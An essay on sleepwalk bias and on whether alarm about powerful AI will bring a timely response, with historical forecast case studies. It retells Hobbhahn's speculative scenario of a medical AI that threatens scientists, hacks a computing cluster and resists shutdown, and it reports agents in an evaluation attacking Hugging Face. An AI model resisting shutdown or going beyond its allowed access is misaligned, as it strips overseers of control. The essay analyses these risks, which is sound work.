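# Sleepwalk bias and whether powerful AI will alarm people enough to act

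## What sleepwalk bias means and the question it raises about AI

Sleepwalk bias is a claimed tendency to overestimate how often people will fail to act against a coming disaster. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) named it in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He suggested that it may make people too pessimistic about existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The idea bears on artificial intelligence because any forecast of an AI disaster includes a forecast, stated or implied, of what governments, companies and the public will do as the danger grows. People may restrain powerful AI in time if it alarms them enough, but they may not if they get used to it gradually.

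In *The next decades might be wild*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn (2022) imagined a public that gets used to alarming AI incidents. In his story of the 2030s, a medical AI tasked with lengthening human life threatens the scientists who work with it. It hacks a large computing cluster and contacts members of the public about an experiment it does not specify. It resists every attempt to shut it down, and its operators have to destroy the whole facility. The incident stays in the news for a few days, about as long as an oil spill did in the 2010s. Hobbhahn presented the story as speculation and said he was not confident in it.

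Anyone persuaded by Schubert would doubt this story's account of the public before its account of the machine. On that view, people who have just had to demolish a building to stop a computer program would want to know how many more such programs exist and would act on them.

Something similar to part of the story happened in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, a swarm of the company's AI agents, programs that pursue long tasks with little supervision, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the newsletter Platformer, two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days examining the incident. Alarmed messages began to circulate within hours of the release of their 91-page report.

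*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) was written by an employee of an AI safety organization who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 15 percent, partly in the belief that politicians and the public would crush the AI companies once the danger became real. The writer still believed this after the attack, but now thought less time remained. A reaction spread over five or ten years had once seemed quick enough, but now seemed as though it might come too late to prevent loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. This differs from Hobbhahn's account, in which the public forgets.

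### The definition and its two causes

Sleepwalking here means failing to act against a disaster that people could have foreseen and averted. A family that watches a damp patch spread until the ceiling falls in has sleepwalked. Sleepwalk bias is overestimating how often this happens. Suppose forecasters look at 100 dangers and expect inaction to turn 50 of them into disasters, but it does so only 30 times. The forecasters have the bias, even though people sleepwalked 30 times. Schubert used this distinction when a commenter answered him with a list of famous failures that included the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis. He replied that he could not tell whether these were cases of people sleepwalking or of observers wrongly expecting them to act. Only the second would be a bias in the opposite direction.

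Some arithmetic shows how much could hang on this for AI. Take someone who puts the chance that companies build AI capable of catastrophe at 60 percent, and the chance that people then fail to stop it at 50 percent. That person's forecast of catastrophe is 30 percent. If the true chance of failing to stop it is 20 percent, the forecast should be 12 percent, with no change at all in anyone's opinion of the technology. (The numbers are invented, but Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, made an argument of this type about AI in 2023.)

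Schubert proposed two causes of sleepwalk bias. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will resist it. If a reservoir's level is falling, anyone can extend the line on a graph to find the date when the city runs out of water. Working out how the water company, the council and a million households will respond before then takes much longer, and the result looks less rigorous.

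The other cause is a confusion between warnings and predictions. A warning describes what will happen unless someone acts, as in "the bath will overflow if you leave the tap on", whereas a prediction describes what will happen taking into account how people will respond. Someone who predicts that "the bath will overflow" has already allowed for the chance that somebody turns off the tap. Schubert thought that people switch between the two without noticing. A sound warning then looks like a bad prediction, because the listener assumes it accounts for people's response when the speaker left that out.

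He also saw why a speaker might prefer to predict. People know that somebody will usually act, so a statement about what happens if nobody does has little force. Telling people that disaster is likely despite all their efforts is more frightening and more likely to move them to act. A prediction is self-defeating if people's belief in it makes it less likely to come true. For example, a pupil may pass because her teacher convinced her that she was going to fail.

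Such predictions are hard to score. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay in the newsletter Unfolding Atlas that builds on Schubert's post, compares them to shots at a target that moves whenever someone fires. In some cases, no public forecast can be accurate. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40 percent without public action and 5 percent with it, and the public acts only on forecasts above 20 percent. A forecast of 40 percent would trigger action and turn out too high, while a forecast of 5 percent would prompt no action and turn out much too low. If public effort instead rises gradually with the forecast, some forecast will stay accurate after people hear it, but the forecaster has to know how the public responds to find it.

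The essay's remedy is to make conditional predictions, which give the probability of an outcome under a stated course of action, such as a 40 percent chance of disaster if nobody acts and 5 percent if people do. Publishing these numbers does not make them wrong. But a prediction of what will happen if nobody acts is still a warning, and Schubert expected people to dismiss warnings, so by his own reasoning he should expect them to dismiss this one too.

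### One consideration among several

Schubert called the bias a *pro tanto* reason to worry less about existential risk. Philosophers use the term for a reason that carries some weight but that other reasons may outweigh. For example, a candidate's lateness is a *pro tanto* reason not to hire her, but an employer might still give her the job.

A commenter under Schubert's post quoted the "law of slow moving disasters" of Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*. The law holds that whenever humanity can see a slow disaster coming, it finds a way to avoid it. A single slow disaster that people saw coming and failed to avert refutes this law. Schubert's claim is about the gap between what people expect and what happens, so it can be true however many such disasters happen, as long as forecasters expected even more. If forecasters expected humanity to avert 98 of 100 slow disasters and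 it averted 95, Adams would be nearly right, but there would be no sleepwalk bias.

Schubert told the commenter that stronger considerations might point the other way, in which case people would be too optimistic about existential risk overall. He was also unsure whether the bias affects professional existential risk researchers. It seemed common enough that they would probably share it, but they had thought about the subject a great deal and might have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. He also warned against relaxing because of his argument, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating just as pessimistic ones can. People who trust others to deal with a problem have less reason to deal with it themselves.

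The post offers little evidence for the bias. Schubert named a few forecasts, from Marx on revolution to the year-2000 computer bug, where he thought people had done more in response than the forecaster expected. Another commenter objected that anyone can collect cases for either side, and that only a representative sample of forecasts would show whether the bias exists.

### When sleepwalking is likely

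After reading the comments, Schubert added five conditions under which he would expect people to sleepwalk.

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- The danger is hard to observe, or it is unclear whether it will materialize at all. Schubert's examples were the financial crisis and, with a "possibly", artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.
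- People can see the danger, but it lacks salience. Salience is how strongly a danger holds people's attention compared with their other concerns. A leaking roof has plenty of it during a storm and almost none in a dry July. Schubert thought climate change lacked the salience to override voters' more immediate worries.
- Conflict or free-riding blocks action. The First World War was his example of conflict. Free-riding is what happens in a shared kitchen, where everyone would like it clean and each person would rather somebody else cleaned it. Climate change appears here as well.
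- The problem is technically harder than people first thought. A town can agree early and unanimously to build a flood wall and then find that the ground will not hold one.

Speed and poor visibility keep people from noticing the danger in time, and low salience partly does too. Conflict and technical difficulty keep people who have noticed the danger from preventing it. Hobbhahn's scenario relies on both conflict and technical difficulty. Competition drives safety-minded small firms out of business, and governments hesitate to regulate companies that can move their headquarters to the highest bidder. Researchers get AI systems to behave 99 percent as intended but find the last 1 percent very hard.

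Schubert also guessed that forecasters expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, without distinguishing enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that do not. Suppose they expect people to sleepwalk into half of all dangers, when people actually sleepwalk into one in ten of the slow, visible ones and seven in ten of the fast, hidden ones. If most dangers are slow and visible, the forecasters are too gloomy on average but still too hopeful about the fast, hidden ones. For AI, the kind of danger matters more than the average. Someone who accepts that sleepwalk bias exists but thinks AI is fast-moving, hard to observe and subject to fierce competition has little reason to discount forecasts of an AI disaster. Someone who expects AI to advance gradually and fail in plain view has much more reason to discount them.

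### Alarm, action, fit and timing

"Will people react?" runs four questions together, and a confident answer to one of them often passes for an answer to all.

Much of the hope that people will be alarmed rests on warning shots, which are AI incidents that do limited harm but show that much worse is possible, as a small fire behind a socket shows that the wiring in the whole house is bad. The writer shaken by the Hugging Face attack called that attack a warning shot. A warning shot that only specialists hear about may have little political effect. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that puts a problem on the political agenda, like the death of a child at a crossing where residents had been asking for traffic lights for years. An incident can be a warning shot, a focusing event, both or neither.

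People who are alarmed may still not act, because acting costs money or means giving up some benefit. In Hobbhahn's story, the public strongly demands regulation of AI companies, much as it did for banks after 2008, but officials fear losing the tax revenue.

Even if governments act on AI, their action may not fit the danger. In Hobbhahn's scenario, governments eventually pass AI safety laws, but these achieve almost nothing except better approval ratings. Someone who judged the response by the number of laws would think it vigorous. Earlier in the scenario, a bill that would have made developers check their systems for basic failures before release gains so many unrelated clauses that its original purpose nearly disappears.

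Whether a response comes in time depends on the response lag, the time from the first visible sign of a danger to a measure that reduces it. For the damp patch, the lag runs from the day someone first notices the stain to the day the roofer finishes, and the family's meetings about the roof do not shorten it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* expresses the fear that the response will be too late because safety research and public awareness grow linearly while AI capabilities grow exponentially.

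For all four answers to be yes, people must become alarmed, act on it, choose the right measures and do so in time. With a generous 80 percent chance at each step, given success at the steps before it, the chance of all four is about 41 percent. Even if sleepwalk bias does lead people to underestimate future alarm, the response could still easily fail at a later step.

### Habituation, the rival effect

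Habituation means that people become less alarmed as a risk or a type of incident becomes familiar. People who move in beside a railway line, for example, soon stop noticing the trains. In Hobbhahn's scenario, people at first worry about giving AI assistants access to their private data, but they stop worrying as the assistants save them time. Odd incidents also become so frequent that no single one stands out.

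Normalization of deviance is an organization's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety rules because none has yet ended badly. For example, a workshop crew takes the guard off a saw to finish a rush job, nobody is hurt, and within a few months the crew has stopped using the guard. Hobbhahn imagines the same habit in the human operators who check AI systems' plans in the 2040s. They start by examining each plan in detail, find that the plans are nearly always good, and end up approving most of them with minor edits.

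The two views disagree most about the effect of repeated incidents. The writer shaken by the Hugging Face attack expects more warning shots, probably worse ones, and counts on them to alarm politicians. If habituation dominates, each incident has to be bigger than the last to produce the same reaction.

Near misses are especially hard to interpret. A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, by luck or by design. A driver who nods off may be saved by design, if a rumble strip wakes him, or by luck, if he drifts across an empty oncoming lane. In both cases he may conclude that he should stop driving tired, or that he can get away with it. In Hobbhahn's scenario, the public draws the second kind of conclusion. Somebody uses a stolen pharmaceutical AI to make a pathogen and releases it at Dubai airport. It kills about 1,000 people, then burns out because it kills its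 hosts faster than it spreads. A slightly different strain could have killed up to two billion, but legislators pass no major law, because the death toll was only 1,000.

Near misses also distort the record we would use to test for sleepwalk bias. Adams counted the absence of nuclear war among humanity's successes. A commenter on Schubert's post objected that the world came very close to a launch several times, and that the Soviet collapse then surprised everyone, which is hardly seeing a disaster coming and finding a way to avoid it. Anyone who counts lucky escapes as successful responses will overrate how well people respond, and will find more sleepwalk bias in old forecasts than was there.

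## Whether past forecasts of disaster underrated the response

Lucky escapes are only one reason why old forecasts are hard to score. Another is that a prediction can defeat itself.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A danger has a 50 percent chance of becoming a disaster if nobody acts. People respond to a published forecast p, written as a fraction, by cutting the risk to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8p), where 0.8 sets how strongly they respond. They remove four-fifths of the risk if a forecaster announces that disaster is certain (p = 1) and do nothing if she announces that there is no danger (p = 0).

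| Published forecast | True risk once people have responded |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

If she publishes 50 percent, the true risk drops to 30 percent. If she then corrects her forecast to 30 percent, people relax and the risk climbs to 38 percent. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is about 36 percent, the solution of p = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8p).

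A reader commenting on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explained why there is usually a forecast that would match the true risk even after being published. If we plot the true risk against the published forecast and the line has no breaks, it must cross the diagonal where the two are equal. As an example of a break, the reader described a friend who hears your guess at his half-marathon time and runs to prove you wrong.

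Publishing the accurate forecast of 36 percent leaves a risk of 36 percent, but falsely claiming that disaster is certain leaves a risk of only 10 percent. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about her record therefore has a reason to exaggerate. The same essay offers this as an explanation of why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. They worry that allowing for society's response would weaken the concern that drives it.

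Suppose published forecasts gave each of 100 such dangers a 50 percent chance of disaster, and 30 disasters happened. If the forecasters meant 50 percent as a prediction and forgot that people would respond, they have sleepwalk bias. If they meant it as a warning of what would happen without a response, they made no mistake. And if the risk was 30 percent all along and nobody responded, they overrated the danger but were right to expect no response. The number of disasters is the same in all three cases, so to use an old forecast as a test, we need to know whether it was a warning or a prediction, what people did, and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

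### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection of the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone, where cases were doubling about every 20 days. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, extended that trend to 20 January 2015 and projected 550,000 cases, or 1.4 million after correcting for an estimated 2.5 actual cases for every one reported. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017), so even the lower projection was about 19 times the reported total.

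That was a warning, though it would be terrible as a prediction. Meltzer and colleagues gave the figures for a world with no additional interventions and no changes in how communities behaved, and they wrote that the high numbers would become very unlikely as help arrived. In another scenario, 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were less likely to infect anyone, and the epidemic was almost over by the same date in January. They also estimated that new cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. If it began two months later, there would be 10,184 new cases a day by the time the model stopped. These are the kind of conditional predictions that the essay on self-defeating forecasts recommends.

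Some press coverage left out the condition. KFF's *CDC Report Estimates Up To 1.4M Ebola Cases By January 2015*, a digest of press coverage, includes a *New York Times* headline that gives the 1.4 million figure without it. The numbers were also out of date when they appeared. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that they rested on three-week-old data, from before the United States and other countries increased their help, and that the CDC said they did not reflect current conditions.

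*Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* reports that Liberia's government declared a state of emergency in August and sent out burial teams. It lists six things that mattered and concludes that no single one explains the outcome. In Montserrado, the county that contains the capital, Monrovia, the number of treatment beds rose from under 100 to more than 500, according to *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014). In many villages and city blocks, local leaders looked for cases themselves, insisted on safe burials and imposed quarantines, usually after a neighbor had caught the disease.

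The CDC's model projected about 23,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014 without further action, and the country reported 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) used the same model to estimate that isolating patients from 23 September onward had prevented about 9,100 cases. Adding those to the 6,218 cases that the refitted model gives for the end of October yields about 15,300, some 7,700 short of the projection. The remaining gap could come from measures taken before 23 September or from changes in behavior that the model did not capture, or the original trend may have been too steep.

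There is good reason to suspect the trend. Ebola spreads by close contact, mostly within families, in treatment facilities and at unsafe burials, and once it has gone through a household it has few new people to infect. Chowell and colleagues found that cases in individual districts grew more slowly than exponentially almost from the start, even in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large intervention. They attributed this to both clustered spread and people's own precautions, and thought it hard to measure how much each contributed. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity to the cessation of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* examines a related explanation, that people differed greatly in their exposure to the virus, and points out that the epidemic died out while the vast majority of the population could still have caught it.

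Some forecasts were too high even though they allowed for a strong response. One model cited in that paper assumed in its best case that much more would be done to stop the disease, and still projected 40,000 cases in Montserrado alone, more than the whole region had. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites research on published Ebola forecasts in which four of seven best-case scenarios still had more deaths than occurred. These forecasters did not assume that people would sleepwalk, so they either underrated how well the response would work or misjudged the disease.

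A study of Lofa County, in northern Liberia, comes closer to isolating the effect of people's response. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* fitted a model to the cases of June and July. With more treatment beds but no change in behavior, half of the model's runs gave at least 13,411 cases by November, far more than occurred. A version in which the community gradually became aware of the disease closely matched the weekly counts. This suggests that awareness slowed the spread, but does not prove it, because clustered spread would also have flattened the curve.

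The CDC's warning may also have helped prevent the outcome it projected. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role in the epidemic, calls the projection key to the speed and scale of the global response. The CDC has an interest in thinking so, but Chowell and colleagues agree that the dire early estimates were probably a catalyst. In Montserrado, however, Nyenswah and colleagues report that the number of bodies collected peaked in the week of 15 September and admissions to treatment units in the week of 22 September. The projection came out on 23 September, so it can hardly have caused the turn there. Sleepwalk bias does not require the forecast to cause the response, since a forecaster can also underrate how people who never hear it will respond to what they see around them.

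Other Ebola forecasts also ran too high. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published studies and found 22 forecasting models that assumed no response beyond what was already in place. Eighteen of them predicted too many cases. The average percentage error grew by 29 percent with each additional week forecast. The CDC's model fits this pattern, since it came within 9 percent of the reported counts when forecasting only about two weeks ahead. The response could explain this, because people have much more time to change course in four months than in two weeks, but clustering also takes time to show. Models that allowed for growth to slow had 90 percent less error, though Chretien and colleagues counted slowing from the response and slowing from clustering together.

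Ebola therefore supports part of Schubert's claim. Forecasts that extended a trend and left out the response were usually much too high. But the omission was usually stated openly, and the mistake of treating these forecasts as predictions was often the reader's.

### Ozone, Y2K and Malthus

Ozone is the clearest example of people heeding a warning. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a phase-out of the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering. Few people now doubt that the danger was real, because the damage had begun and the chemistry was well understood. But Molina and Rowland were predicting,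 correctly, what the gases would do if people kept releasing them. To count ozone as a case of sleepwalk bias, we would need to find people who predicted that governments would fail to agree, and to know how many predicted the opposite.

Schubert's list includes the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Forecasts ranged from engineers' warnings about unrepaired systems to flat predictions that power grids and banks would collapse. Companies and governments spent years, and by common estimates hundreds of billions of dollars, on repairs. When the date came, there were scattered faults but no disaster.

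Those who predicted collapse from Y2K were wrong, but they may have overestimated the computer problem rather than underestimated how people would respond. A commenter on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* raised this objection to the examples Scott Adams gave for his law of slow-moving disasters, asking how many of them had really been coming, since the media love to announce impending disasters. Y2K sceptics make the same point when they note that countries that prepared much less also had little trouble. The usual reply is that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Neither side can test what would have happened without the repairs. If half the feared failures were never going to happen, only the half that people prevented is evidence of sleepwalk bias.

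Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population, if unchecked, grows faster than the food supply. Adams counted him as a failed prophet whom better farming had refuted. Another commenter under Schubert's post objected that Malthus had said only that food would run out if population grew without limit, and that he had also described what could limit it. Hunger, disease and war raise the death rate, and people can lower the birth rate by, for example, marrying later. On this reading, Malthus gave a warning, which nobody has refuted, because population never grew without limit.

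Some of his later followers did make predictions. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programs anyone started. There were famines in the 1970s, but nothing on that scale. New varieties of wheat and rice had raised harvests, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did then. Ehrlich is a better case for Schubert than Malthus is, because he gave a date, a number and a judgment that the response would fall short, and all three were too pessimistic. He underrated the plant breeders, who had started work on those varieties well before his book appeared, so his prediction was not self-defeating either.

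### War, finance and the climate

The commenter who gave Schubert a list of famous failures began with the First World War. He wrote that the crisis of 1914 lasted more than a month, long enough to expect that the diplomats would surely work something out. By the test in Schubert's reply, this example counts against Schubert only if people at the time really expected the diplomats to succeed, and the commenter had supplied that expectation himself.

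There is some evidence that the expectation was real in 1914. London government bond prices hardly moved until late July, four weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo, although a general war would hurt bondholders. Investors apparently thought that governments would settle the matter, as they had settled earlier crises in the Balkans. This is the opposite error to sleepwalk bias, and Schubert's list of conditions already allows for it, under conflict.

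The financial crisis of 2008 is harder to classify. In March 2007, Ben Bernanke, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the trouble with risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. He underestimated the danger, but he was not relying on a future rescue. The traders in the commenter's account come closer to wrongly predicting vigilance. They believed that the authorities had learned how to prevent recessions, so each felt free to be reckless. If enough traders reasoned like this, their optimism helped to cause the crisis, much as a warning can help to prevent the disaster it predicts.

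Whether forecasters underrated the response to the 2008 financial crisis also depends on when they made their forecasts. The authorities failed to act as the danger grew, so anyone who trusted them in 2007 was too hopeful. By the autumn of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed, some people were predicting a second Great Depression. Governments then propped up the banks, and central banks cut interest rates close to zero. The slump was severe but much milder than that of the 1930s, so anyone who had despaired of the authorities in October 2008 had underrated their response.

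One commenter offered climate change as a disaster that happened despite the warnings. Another asked twice whether disaster had in fact happened, and was told that it was under way, with dying coral reefs among the evidence. Neither can be proved wrong, because there is no agreed date and threshold for when climate change counts as a disaster.

We can score predictions about how people would respond to climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave governments an authoritative scientific warning in its first report, in 1990, and global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then. Anyone who predicted in 1990 that the world would soon cut its emissions was too optimistic about people. But many researchers now think the most extreme of the standard emissions scenarios is unlikely, partly because solar and wind power have become so cheap. *Predictions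 about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes the progress largely to the warnings themselves and says the direst predictions will probably not come true. The early optimists and the direst forecasters can both be wrong if people respond to a slow danger late but substantially. In that case, early forecasts of inaction look right for decades before they start to look too gloomy.

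### COVID-19

The 2020 pandemic left much better records of what people did and what forecasters expected. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, studied how much of Americans' staying at home was due to government orders. They used cellphone data on visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020, according to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*. They compared businesses in the same commuting area under different local rules, such as two similar shops on either side of a county line. Since the customers faced the same epidemic, a difference in visits would show the effect of the rules.

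Visits fell by more than 60 percentage points, and legal orders accounted for only about 7 of those points. People began staying away before the orders came, and they stayed away more in counties with more deaths. They also switched from crowded shops to quieter ones in the same line of business. Lifting the orders had as modest an effect as imposing them. An update from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports that orders had a modest effect in two later periods as well. A forecaster who considered only government action would have missed most of the response.

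Many forecasters left out people's reactions. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) analyzed 490,210 forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States from 61 models. The forecasts were made between April 2020 and March 2021 and extended up to 20 weeks ahead. The researchers could identify only one model in which a rise in deaths automatically led to a stronger response. In that model, restrictions began when projected deaths in a place passed 8 per million people a day. The model was also among the most accurate at long range.

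To check whether the reaction really mattered, Rahmandad and colleagues built a deliberately simple model of their own, with this equation at its center:

β = β₀ · w / (1 + αf)^γ

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the virus, β₀ is its starting value, and w adjusts for the weather. f is the risk of death as people have recently perceived it, and α and γ set how strongly they react to it. When deaths rise, f rises and β falls, because people and governments take more precautions. With this term, the model ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead, against much more elaborate models. Without it, the model did worse than most of the others. They acknowledge that they built the model after the events, so hindsight may have improved its results.

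The equation also works in reverse. When deaths fall, people perceive less risk and go back to their old habits, and the next wave begins. A forecaster who ignores these reactions will be too pessimistic while deaths are rising and too optimistic once they start to fall. The reactions tend to hold an epidemic roughly level, which is why a naive forecast that next month's deaths would equal last week's beat many of the models. Ignoring how people react is a common mistake in epidemic forecasting, but it produces excessive pessimism only about half the time.

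Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists, statisticians and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The researchers asked them to predict the year's total deaths and infections, not to warn about them, and their estimates were far too low.

| UK in 2020 | Experts (median) | Public (median) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
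| Deaths from COVID-19 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |

Each person also gave a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. For deaths, 36 percent of the experts and 10 percent of the public gave a range that did contain it. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey from March 2020, likewise found that British health workers and the general public both underestimated how bad the pandemic would be. In a German survey that Recchia and colleagues mention, actual deaths passed the median forecast for the whole year after 16 days.

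These people did not expect Britain to sleepwalk into something worse than what happened. The public thought the virus was more than three times as deadly as it was, but still forecast too few deaths because they expected only about one twenty-fifth of the infections that occurred. The survey did not ask for their reasons. They may have trusted the lockdown, then two weeks old, to stop the spread. But people are also bad at imagining exponential growth, so they may have given a low number regardless of what they thought of the government.

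Together with the Ebola case, this suggests that the bias depends on how people make their forecasts. Schubert's point about extending trends applies to modelers working from a growth curve, but not to people who are asked for a number and have no curve in mind. In April 2020, such people were too optimistic.

### What a fair sample would look like

People supplied all the historical cases above from memory, which is selective. Schubert recalled averted disasters, while his critic recalled the *Titanic*. A comment quoted in the same thread added the collapse of major fisheries and the loss of North America's chestnut trees. It also suggested that survivors, and children who never knew how good things had been, tend to decide that a disaster wasn't so bad. If so, some failures are missing from the record because people no longer think of them as failures.

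Collecting forecasts more systematically does not help if the rule for including them is wrong. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed a set of forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to the University of Bath's *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left* (2024), a blog post, the set had 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and the dates of 48 had passed uneventfully by the end of 2020. But as Rode pointed out, we can only ever observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be left to score one that came true. Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that included uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. The forecasts that are easiest to find are therefore likely to be the least careful.

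To sample forecasts fairly, researchers would set the selection rule before looking at the outcomes. They might include every dated forecast about a possible disaster in a chosen set of newspapers and journals over 20 years, counting reassuring ones like Bernanke's as well as alarming ones like Ehrlich's. People who did not know the outcomes would judge whether each forecast was a warning or a prediction and how much response it assumed. Specialists would then estimate what would have happened without that response, which is the weakest step, as Y2K shows.

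Scoring forecasts of the response itself avoids that step. A forecast such as "Governments will ban this chemical within ten years" can be checked without guessing how bad the chemical would have been. If forecasters give such statements an average chance of 40 percent and 60 percent of them come true, they underrate people's willingness to act. This would test the core of Schubert's claim directly, though it would not show whether the action worked.

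The sample would also have to be fairly large. If forecasters said 50 percent about dangers that came true 30 percent of the time, a standard statistical test would need about 50 separate dangers to have a good chance of detecting the gap. For a gap of 10 points, it would need about 200. The 22 Ebola models, 18 of which overestimated, count as only one danger because they all forecast the same epidemic, and if it had taken a different course, most of them would have been wrong together. Rahmandad and colleagues give a similar caution about their own results, since the epidemics in different American states rose and fell together.

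Their collection is nevertheless the nearest of these to a fair sample. The teams had submitted their forecasts to a public archive before anyone knew the outcome, so nobody could pick out the embarrassing ones afterward. The Ebola review comes next, though it could include only published models. Both concern epidemics, in which deaths mount over weeks and frighten people nearby, and individuals can protect themselves without waiting for a treaty. By Schubert's own conditions, people are least likely to sleepwalk into this kind of danger. The best evidence that forecasters leave out the response therefore comes from a setting where the response is unusually strong, and it is weak evidence about dangers that spread fast, stay hidden or can't be stopped unless rivals cooperate.

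## Arguments over whether powerful AI will alarm people in time

Epidemics are a poor guide to how the public will react to AI, so people have mostly based their predictions on what they expect of the technology and of politics. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) objected that stories of AI disaster tend to assume an "inattentive humanity" that either misses the danger or does little about it, leaving a few AI safety researchers to rescue everyone else.

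### Barnett's case against an inattentive humanity

Barnett's reasons for expecting a strong reaction can be set out as three premises.

1. AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, which gives people time to watch individual systems fail and to study the failures.
2. People think ahead and often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts.
3. Survival is a natural thing to care about.

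He concluded that governments will adopt broad safety rules, and tighten them as AI grows more powerful, whether or not the people who worry about AI today campaign for them. He also gave a date and a probability for rules requiring developers to test their systems for deception.

Barnett posted this on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and on the day a summit on AI safety opened in Britain. He was impressed that governments had acted when AI had done so little harm, and he expected them to do much more as the technology spread. He also quoted a comment by Schubert on Hobbhahn's story, in which people forget a rogue medical AI as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert wrote that people understand oil spills, and one spill does not normally make them fear a wave of others. He expected people to react very differently to an AI that causes harm, because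 it is new and poorly understood and the technology gets more powerful every year.

Barnett's argument depends most on the premise that AI will grow gradually and noticeably until dangerous systems arrive. In a 2011 debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement that hits on some deep insights and builds an AI able to improve itself. He thought such an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate the project, because nobody would know about it. By 2023, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely. A commenter answered that gradual progress so far does not rule out a sudden jump once AI systems can do AI research without people, and that regulation could not keep up with such a jump.

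People outside the field also have to notice AI's progress. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Rutger Bregman, who has never written a line of code, describes having AI build apps, websites and a voice-controlled teleprompter. He thinks the gap between what these systems can do and what most people assume they can do has kept widening. That is one writer's impression, but if he is right, steady and visible progress won't necessarily make the public more aware of what AI can do.

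Other commenters challenged Barnett's evidence. One wrote that the policies he cited had taken a huge amount of work, much of it by the AI safety community, and thought the situation would be very different without that work. The commenter concluded that the effort should continue.

This objection works better against Barnett's advice than against his forecast. Sleepwalk bias concerns whether people will act, and that includes campaigners. If forecasters say that nobody will act, and worried citizens then persuade a president to act, the forecasters were wrong. But if campaigners read Barnett, decide that the rules will come anyway and stop campaigning, they may make the rules less likely. Barnett replied that there was little point in predicting what would happen without campaigners, since they would almost certainly carry on. But he also wanted them to move some of their effort from general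 campaigning to neglected problems, and in his reply he did not say how much they could move before his forecast failed.

Another commenter suggested that China's early AI rules might show what governments do without pressure from fears of human extinction, since those fears had less influence on policy there. China published draft rules on deepfakes in January 2022, and its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect that March. In 2023 it regulated generative AI, requiring companies to check their training data and deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. The European Union had also drafted its AI Act before fear of extinction from AI was widespread.

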